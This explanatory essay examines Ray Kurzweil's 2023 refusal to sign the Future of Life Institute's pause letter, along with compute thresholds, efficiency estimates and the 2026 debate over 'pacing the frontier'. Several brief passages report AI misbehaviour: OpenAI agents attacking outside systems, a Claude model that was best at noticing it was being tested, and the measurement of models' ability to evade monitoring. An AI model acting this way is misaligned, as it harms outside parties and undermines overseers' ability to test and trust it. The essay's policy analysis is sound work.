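# Ray Kurzweil's refusal to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments

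## What did Kurzweil say, and what was he answering?

In the spring of 2023 the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil declined to sign an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In a two-paragraph statement, he wrote that the letter's criterion was too vague to apply and that anyone who paused might fall far behind those who continued. He also believed that developers could address the signatories' safety concerns without giving up AI's benefits in medicine, education and energy. Kurzweil had been predicting human-level AI since the 1990s, and he worked for Google, one of the few companies able to build the kind of system the letter covered.

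### The pause letter

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Fortune (2023), reporting the launch on 29 March, named the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the institute's co-founders. FLI staff wrote the text. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations, while the other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

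The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023. About a week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that learns from vast quantities of text to answer questions and carry out instructions. In it, FLI asked every AI laboratory to "immediately pause", for six months or longer, any training run meant to produce something more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the stage at which a developer produces a model, by running data through it and adjusting it over weeks or months of heavy computation. "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general," FLI wrote. Labs could go on selling and improving the models they already had, and FLI wanted them to focus on making those models more accurate, safer and easier to interpret.

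In the letter, FLI said the pause had to be "public and verifiable" and to "include all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". FLI was therefore not proposing that some laboratories stop while their rivals carried on, although it did not specify in the letter who the key actors were, who would check on them, or how.

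The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, audited and overseen by outside experts, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted developers to help policymakers build up regulation much faster, including new authorities for AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. FLI conceded in the FAQ that all of this would take longer than six months. It hoped only that competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely.

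FLI based its case for a pause on questions about where the race was heading, from propaganda and the loss of jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the computation they used. FLI argued that this point had already come.

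More than 1,100 people had signed by the time of Fortune's report. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s PDF of 5 May 2023 gives 27,565 signatures, and its website showed 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly nine in ten signatures came in the first six weeks. Bengio and Russell head the list of prominent names, with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari a little further down. The early list included people who had never agreed to sign, added by pranksters or malicious users after somebody leaked the letter before FLI was ready. FLI said that it then tightened its checks and that the names at the top were genuine.

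Unlike Kurzweil, some people declined to sign because they thought FLI had asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger.

### Kurzweil's background and his stake in the matter

Kurzweil first became known as an inventor, whose work included a 1970s machine that read print aloud to blind people. He is now better known for his forecasts. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* (2024) recounts that in 1999 he predicted computers would match human intelligence in every domain by 2029, when leading researchers thought it would take much longer. He also expects that by 2045 people will have merged with AI through brain-computer links and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold, which he calls the singularity.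 He repeated both dates in a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* (2025).

Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering in December 2012. Search Engine Journal noted at the time that Google had already invested in Singularity University, which he co-founded. Singularity University later became Singularity Group, a company that promotes what it calls exponential technology to executives, investors and officials, and Kurzweil was on its board in 2023. He was still at Google in September 2026, when Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that he would also advise Subsense, a small firm working on a brain-computer interface.

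All this gave him something to lose from a pause. Google was working on a rival to GPT-4. It announced its Gemini model in December 2023 and claimed that Gemini equalled or exceeded OpenAI's model, the lawyer and technology writer Losey (2023) reported in *Ray Kurzweil*. Google's head, Sundar Pichai, had responded to the pause letter by agreeing that AI needed regulation, but he did not endorse a moratorium, according to Fortune (2023). Singularity Group's business depends on the expectation of rapid technical change.

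Kurzweil also had a more personal stake. He was 75 in 2023, and he hopes to reach what he calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which a year of medical progress adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy. In the Barcelona talk, he predicted that medical advances driven by AI would bring this about around 2032. Someone his age who believes this has reason to worry that any delay to AI could mean dying before that point.

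None of it refutes what he wrote. Whether a criterion is clear enough to apply does not depend on who complains about it. His salary does not explain his optimism very well either, since he published the 2029 forecast thirteen years before Google hired him. Ties to Google also did not determine which side people took. FLI's list of signatories includes three research scientists at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and one of the three co-founded FLI. The signatories had interests too. Musk reportedly began planning a competitor to OpenAI's ChatGPT after he signed. Kurzweil's position at Google is a reason to check his claims against the evidence and to notice where he asserts something without arguing for it.

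### What the statement says

Kurzweil's statement, *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023), is dated April 2023 on his website. It opens by referring to the letter to "pause" research on AI "more powerful than GPT-4". He quotes "pause" and "more powerful than GPT-4" from FLI, but "research on AI" is his own wording, and it widens the proposal. FLI had asked for a halt to the training of a few very large models. A chemist using an existing model to search for new drugs, or a computer scientist studying why GPT-4 makes mistakes, is doing AI research but would not have had to stop. Kurzweil may not have intended anything by the change, and the title on his website refers to large language models, which is much closer to FLI's target. Still, a reader who knew the letter only through his statement would think it proposed a broader ban than it did.

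His first complaint is that "this criterion is too vague to be practical". He does not say whether the problem is measuring how powerful a model is or predicting its power before training, and he does not suggest a better criterion.

Kurzweil next raises "a serious coordination problem", in which everyone might gain by acting together but each stands to lose by acting alone. Those who agree to a pause, he writes, "may fall far behind corporations or nations that disagree". This is a claim about relative position. He does not write that those who carried on would be less careful, or that the world would be more dangerous with them in front. Many people who oppose a pause believe this, and it would be a stronger objection, because a partial pause would then do harm even by the standards of those who want one. But it requires a further premise about who the holdouts are and how they would behave,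 which Kurzweil's statement does not include.

Kurzweil then argues that a pause would hold back the "tremendous benefits" of advancing AI in medicine and health, education, renewable energy and "scores of other fields". His other two objections, vagueness and defection, concern the difficulty of carrying out a pause, and a supporter could hope to answer them with a sharper definition and a binding agreement. But if the benefits are as large as Kurzweil believes, even a well-defined pause that everyone observed would do some harm by delaying them.

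At the end of the first paragraph, Kurzweil writes that he "didn't sign, because" he thinks there is "a more tailored way" to deal with the signatories' worries about safety, one that would leave "these vital lines of research" intact. Read strictly, this is his only stated reason for not signing. He uses the word "because" nowhere else in the statement, and the sentences before it criticize the proposal. His case therefore depends largely on the more tailored way, which he does not describe.

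In the second paragraph, Kurzweil writes that he knows "that safety is a critical issue" because he took part in the 2017 conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that FLI cites in the pause letter. He asks for "more nuance" in order to gain AI's benefits for health and productivity "while avoiding the real perils". He leaves out much of what FLI had proposed, never mentioning the length of the pause, the safety protocols it was meant to produce, or the moratorium that governments were to impose if the laboratories did not all stop voluntarily.

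### How it reached the public, and who replied

The statement spread slowly, mostly through Singularity Group. One of the group's representatives gave it to the technology journalist John Koetsier, who reported it at Forbes and summarised his article on his own site (Koetsier, in *Ray Kurzweil says no to AI research pause*). Koetsier's article dates from 1 May 2023 or later, because it mentions the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's recent resignation from Google, which became news that day. Singularity Hub, the group's online magazine, ran the statement on 5 May, and Singularity Group (2023) issued it as a press release on 9 May with almost no change to the wording. The release introduces Kurzweil as a co-founder and board member of the group. One syndicated copy, Singularity Group's *Statement from Ray Kurzweil, Inventor, Best-Selling Author, and Futurist* (2023), also calls him a director of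 engineering at Google, but neither version presents the statement as Google's view.

Most people who wrote about Kurzweil's statement approved of it, and several overstated it. In Search Engine Journal's *Ray Kurzweil Rebuts Calls To Pause AI Research*, Roger Montti presented the second objection as a claim that all nations must agree or the pause fails from the start. Kurzweil had written only that those who paused "may" fall behind. Montti also explained the charge of vagueness by arguing that FLI had treated GPT-4 as the only kind of AI, an argument that does not appear in the statement. Losey quoted the first paragraph under the heading "Do Not Pause Now" and imagined Kurzweil urging Google to go faster, though the statement doesn't mention speeding up. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the statement under a more neutral title, *Opinion letter from Ray Kurzweil on request for 6 month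 delay*, but the comment above it dismisses the pause as nonsense. Koetsier was more divided. He agreed that not everyone would stop, and himself introduced the "bad guys" who would carry on regardless, but he added that "the risks are real as well".

No leading pause supporter appears to have answered Kurzweil by name, but FLI's FAQ, first published on 31 March, had already addressed both of his practical objections in general terms. FLI said that a limit on the computation used in training could determine which systems counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", and that six months was too short for rivals to catch up. Kurzweil wrote in April and did not address either answer.

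The FAQ has no question about the benefits a pause might give up. FLI came closest to addressing this when it recalled that scientists had halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, and argued that stepping back in this way can speed up later progress. Koetsier did address Kurzweil's point about medicine and energy directly. He observed that FLI was more worried about systems like ChatGPT, which were starting to compete with people at tasks of all kinds, than about AI for health, education and renewable energy.

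## Was "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to work?

A laboratory that wanted to follow the pause letter would have had to decide, before starting a training run, whether the result would be more powerful than GPT-4. FLI included no test for this in the letter, and "powerful" has several plausible meanings. It could mean a model's size, which engineers measure in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It could mean training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It could also mean test scores or the ability to do dangerous things.

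A model can pass GPT-4 on one of these measures and not on another. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in 2024 as a small, cheap model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 sets of test questions into a scale of general capability, on which GPT-4o-mini scores 1.66 and the original GPT-4 scores 1.60. A rule based on test scores would therefore have stopped GPT-4o-mini, even though a rule based on size would probably have allowed it. A model's danger is even harder to infer from the other measures. The Future of Life Institute's own FAQ mentioned researchers who in 2022 got a drug-design model, a specialized program far smaller than GPT-4, to generate new biochemical weapons.

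OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, citing competition and safety in its March 2023 technical report. Google could therefore only guess whether a planned model would exceed GPT-4 in either respect. GPT-4's test scores were public, but a developer learns a new model's scores only after training it, and training was the stage that FLI wanted to halt. Forecasts could have helped a little, since OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. But the pause would then have depended on forecasts from companies that had an incentive to forecast low.

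### How supporters replied

FLI was not consistent about the meaning either. In one FAQ answer, it described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which suggests size. In another, it proposed limiting training compute, which it called "a good proxy" for power, but did not name a figure.

The compute proxy answers the charge of vagueness well, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before starting it. FLI also said its call concerned only a very small pool of developers, which makes borderline cases rarer. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about sixty times as much compute as GPT-3. A successor planned with a similar increase would have exceeded the threshold wherever FLI had set it.

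The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the letter with reservations. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), he argued that petitions never come with every detail settled, and that people who wait for the details before signing will never manage to coordinate. That is a fair reply to someone deciding whether to sign, but it is less useful to a laboratory asked to stop "immediately", which needs to know what to stop. Mowshowitz also defended limiting training, because training a large model is slow and expensive and requires specialised equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on an existing model.

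Anthony Aguirre, another FLI co-founder, later offered a different defence. In his view, the call rested on an out-of-control race to run ever larger training experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, rather than on any particular capability or risk. This explains why FLI wanted a pause. It doesn't settle who must stop, but it makes that rule easier to write. If the problem is the race to scale up, then compute is what FLI wanted to limit rather than a proxy for danger, and "no run bigger than the biggest so far" would work as a criterion once OpenAI disclosed its compute figure.

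Aguirre added that the pause should not end until there was a way to assure safety. That makes it open-ended, and whether a compute limit works depends heavily on how long the pause lasts.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a stated number of operations. For most language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6×10²⁵ operations (FLOP). The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance. An inspector can roughly check the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

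Governments began adopting such thresholds within months of the letter. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of those models' safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that carries "systemic risk", and since August 2025 developers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But a developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold or change the threshold as algorithms improve.

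California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) listed it in November among the state's current laws. The law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the debate over measurement by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier models.

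Lawmakers on two continents found a workable replacement for "more powerful than GPT-4", which counts against Kurzweil's claim that the criterion was impractical. The comparison is weaker, though, because they agreed on what to measure but set thresholds that differ tenfold. Outsiders estimate GPT-4's training compute at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one. Also, none of these laws requires anyone to stop. If California sets its threshold slightly too low, a company files an unnecessary report, whereas the same mistake under a pause would halt one company's main project while a rival just under the threshold carried on.

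### Why a fixed number loosens

A compute threshold tracks capability only as long as a given amount of compute produces the same capability, and it produces more each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software lets a developer reach the same level with less compute. This gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from better training data as well as better model designs.

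Ho and colleagues estimated how fast it rises. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 benchmark results. They then assumed that capability, C, grows with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. To isolate k, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models in the same generation use the same methods and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about six, so each year a developer needs roughly a sixth of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability.

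They rightly call this estimate highly uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models imply a fourfold gain per year, the LLaMA 3.1 models imply a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models, an assumption they lacked the data to test.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure by experiment. They trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by 3.7. If those gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than the estimate for GPT-4, and they did not test the later stages of training. Leading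 laboratories also have unpublished methods. The rate at the frontier is probably higher than 1.9, but nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

Suppose governments had set a limit in March 2023 at GPT-4's estimated 2×10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how far the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen at four possible rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fall after six months | Fall after three years | FLOP needed to match GPT-4 after three years |
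|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han, gains combined) | 1.4 times | 7 times | 3×10²⁴ |
| 4 times (Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 2) | 2 times | 64 times | 3×10²³ |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 2.4 times | 216 times | 9×10²² |
| 20 times (Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1) | 4.5 times | 8,000 times | 2.5×10²¹ |

At the central rate, a laboratory that obeyed the limit in September 2023 could have built a model that would have taken about 5×10²⁵ FLOP with the methods of March 2023. The limit would have loosened somewhat but would still have ruled out a very large jump. By March 2026 it would have allowed the equivalent of 4×10²⁷ FLOP and lost nearly all of its original meaning. The objection is therefore weak against a six-month pause but strong against the open-ended one that Aguirre wanted. The drift would have continued even during a pause because, as Mowshowitz pointed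 out, laboratories would have remained free to collect data and improve their techniques.

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has urged since June 2026 that the one for large developers come down to 10²⁵ FLOP, 机器之心 reports. The investor David Sacks objected that a bill Anthropic had drafted with that figure would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP gets cheaper as chips improve. A fixed threshold can therefore miss an efficient frontier model while covering a growing number of ordinary companies behind the frontier.

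### What Anthropic would measure instead

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The California definition does not cover a model below that threshold, however capable it is. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also said a developer that put no limit on its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Much of it now goes into experiments and producing training data, which are not counted in the compute for one model's training run.

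backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶. He guessed that even with the latest methods it would take about that much to match Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. If he is right, a compute limit could still hold back the very strongest models, for now.

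In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses how to slow frontier AI development without halting it. The paper responds to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

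His main reason is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but o3 scores higher on Anthropic's index of general capability, 149 against 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cautions that Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, but the gap is large.

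Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to such a limit. First, a developer could make its loss look worse and sacrifice almost nothing, since customers do not pay for loss, whereas making a finished product look weak would require weakening it or lying. Second, a developer could keep the first stage small and rely on much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. His evidence for this danger is preliminary. Among four recent Claude models in Anthropic's automated tests, those built on larger pretrained models misbehaved less, but the largest was also the best at noticing that it was being tested.

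机器之心 reports that Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the general capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans remain involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release.

These measures are closer than compute to what worried FLI, but they bring back some of the original difficulty. Nobody can score a model before training it, so these measures suit a rule about when to stop and check better than a ban on starting. A general capability score also depends on which tests it uses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted and worse on a test involving images, so one model can be more powerful than another at some tasks and less powerful at others.

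Kurzweil was right that FLI's phrase was too vague to apply as written, but FLI could have fixed that by setting a numerical limit, which would have worked for a six-month pause. A longer pause would have required someone to keep revising the limit, and the laboratories subject to it would have held most of the information needed to do that.

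## Would those who paused have fallen behind?

Kurzweil's worry about falling behind would have remained even if FLI had set an exact compute limit. A simple game shows when that worry is justified. Two laboratories each decide whether to pause or race on, without knowing what the other will do. Each laboratory's result is given as a number, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative, since Kurzweil gave none.

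| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

Lab A does better by racing, whatever Lab B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pause don't solve it, because each lab does better by breaking its promise.

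The Future of Life Institute disputed the advantage of racing alone, arguing in its FAQ that nobody "wins" by launching, or even developing, AI that may be uncontrollable. If so, a laboratory that races alone reaches the danger first and suffers the consequences along with everyone else. Suppose its payoff is therefore 2 instead of 4. If its rival pauses, a laboratory then gets 3 by pausing and only 2 by racing, so neither has a reason to abandon a joint pause.

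A laboratory still does better to race if its rival races, so each needs some confidence that the other will pause. If Lab A thinks Lab B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, on average. Racing is worth 2 whatever B does, so pausing is better only if p is above one half. Two laboratories that would both rather pause could still race out of suspicion if they had no way to check on each other.

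The true payoff for the next model after GPT-4 was probably closer to Kurzweil's 4. Later models did not escape human control, and they brought their makers customers and investment. FLI's argument fits a much more capable system, and in 2023 nobody knew how many more training runs it would take to build one.

### What FLI's proposal could and could not prevent

FLI had asked for a verifiable pause by all key actors, so Kurzweil's objection does not count against the proposal as written. Someone who thought it foolish for OpenAI to stop alone could still sign the letter. FLI even agreed with much of Kurzweil's view of the problem. It suggested in the FAQ that the companies would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

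Kurzweil could have replied that the other developers would never all agree to pause. A voluntary pause requires every leading laboratory to agree, and a government moratorium binds only the developers that the government can reach. He had written of "corporations or nations", and nations are harder to bring into a pause than corporations.

FLI answered that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", but gave no estimate of how far behind the others were. Its answer also assumes that the pause would end on time, although FLI expected the work that the pause was meant to start to take longer than six months. FLI did not say what a country under a moratorium should do if the six months ended with the safety rules unfinished and a country outside the moratorium halfway to catching up. The answer does not apply to the open-ended pause that Aguirre defended, which has no time limit.

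Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-month American pause would erase at least two thirds of that lead and perhaps all of it.

### Would less careful developers take the lead?

Other opponents of a pause went further than Kurzweil in 2023, arguing that it would make AI more dangerous because the developers who carried on would be the less careful ones.

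Their argument considers the pause that governments would probably adopt, not an ideal one. Each country could gain economic and military power by refusing to join, or by joining and cheating, so the pause would probably cover only part of the world. The researchers who cared least about safety would then join laboratories elsewhere, and some developers inside the pausing countries would secretly train models on computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest more to take advantage of it. Meanwhile, careful laboratories could test their safety methods only on models no stronger than GPT-4.

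These opponents also feared what would happen when the pause ended. Chips would have kept improving, so developers could suddenly train much larger models, with little time to study the stages in between. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a sixteenfold increase over a decade. But over six months the same rate gives an increase of only about 15 per cent, and few researchers would emigrate because of such a short pause. The argument is serious against a long moratorium in a few countries, but much weaker against the pause FLI requested.

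In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, FLI president Max Tegmark called the problem of competition with China "overhyped" and said that technology lobbyists used it to block regulation. He argued that China had cracked down on its own technology companies more than the United States had, because the Communist Party feared that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. In his view, each government could therefore restrain its own developers out of self-interest, and the governments could negotiate afterwards.

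Tegmark's reply gives the Party a reason to control private companies, but much less reason to expect the Party to hold back a project that it controls itself. Opponents of a pause have to assume that the current leaders are the careful ones, which has become harder to believe since OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had declined to sign because the letter asked for too little, also thought that a partial halt would fail, so in his TIME essay he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track the sale of advanced chips and keep lowering the limit on compute as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

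Enforcement of this kind changes the payoffs directly. Even if a side that races alone would otherwise get 4 points, a penalty of more than 1 point for racing makes pausing the better choice whatever the other side does. But the threat has to be credible, and a nuclear power could retaliate against an airstrike. Some opponents of a pause also fear that any world authority strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny.

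### From the pause letter to "pacing"

No leading laboratory paused in 2023. Tegmark told Albergotti that September that he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. He compared the companies to drivers heading at full speed towards a cliff hidden in fog, with a lot of money just over the edge. He said many of them hoped to get there first and use the power they gained to stop those behind.

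This is close to the trap Kurzweil had described, but Tegmark drew the opposite conclusion. Since companies could not be expected to stop by themselves, he wanted governments to make them first prove that a system was safe, as drug companies must. Any developer that could not yet do so would have to wait.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, signed a statement describing the same problem. *Pacing the Frontier* said that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

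Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once argued much as Kurzweil did. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called a pause "just not possible", because geopolitical adversaries would keep building the technology and investors with trillions of dollars opposed even slight restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei still opposed a halt but wanted companies to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the misbehaving OpenAI agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. Under his proposal, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

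He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
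3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one a company can take alone without slowing down. Outside evaluators would supply some of the verification that a joint pause requires. The step that would limit the pace still depends on competitors, and Amodei accepted that China further limits how much companies can slow down. He wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk".

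Amodei also wrote that the 2023 proposal had "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment (whether an AI system reliably does what people intend) to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models offer researchers plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

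He has a good point about laboratory research, but FLI also wanted to use the pause to write shared rules and build up regulation. Governments could have begun tracking large stocks of chips or deciding who should inspect laboratories without a deceptive model to study. If governments had done more of this in 2023, Amodei would have had less to ask for in 2026.

### How rivals, the White House and critics responded

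The heads of competing companies supported him within hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter and now ran a competing laboratory, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these statements committed a company to a particular speed. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their appeal was otherwise a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

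President Trump was unpersuaded. According to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that AI needed some regulation but named no rules, blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" and did not want to give up the American lead over China. He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Congress was unlikely to overrule him. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described it as divided and inactive on AI, and expected no significant safety law before a major incident. The journalist Elliot Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

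Other critics distrusted the companies more than they feared China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believed Amodei was sincere but noted that his proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Without such legal backing, he expected evaluators either to depend on the industry's money or to earn so much less than the companies' staff that they would eventually apply for jobs at those companies. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

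Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from restricting output. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed another way to structure safety talks. Kurzweil did not raise this difficulty, but it strengthens his case against relying on the laboratories to arrange a pause themselves, because they might need the government's permission even if every chief executive wanted one.

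### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can make AI safe. He now wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to pace the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. He added that the White House had recommended similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence, so the administration had accepted part of his plan despite Trump's first reaction.

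Under the speed limit, a company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait, and Amodei also announced a six-week delay to a pretraining run.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last estimate is somewhat too low.

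That last estimate is also relevant to the 2023 proposal, because FLI's pause would have stopped large training runs and left most research alone. A laboratory that paused might have fallen behind by much less than six months. The setback would probably have been a larger share of the pause than in Lifland's example, because progress in 2023 depended more on building bigger models. But if a pause sets developers back only slightly, it also gives the world little extra time.

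Lifland wants a real pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He thinks the United States should stop first, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would therefore be temporary if others rejected it, which limits how far the pausing side could fall behind. But negotiators would have only a few months before the lead ran out.

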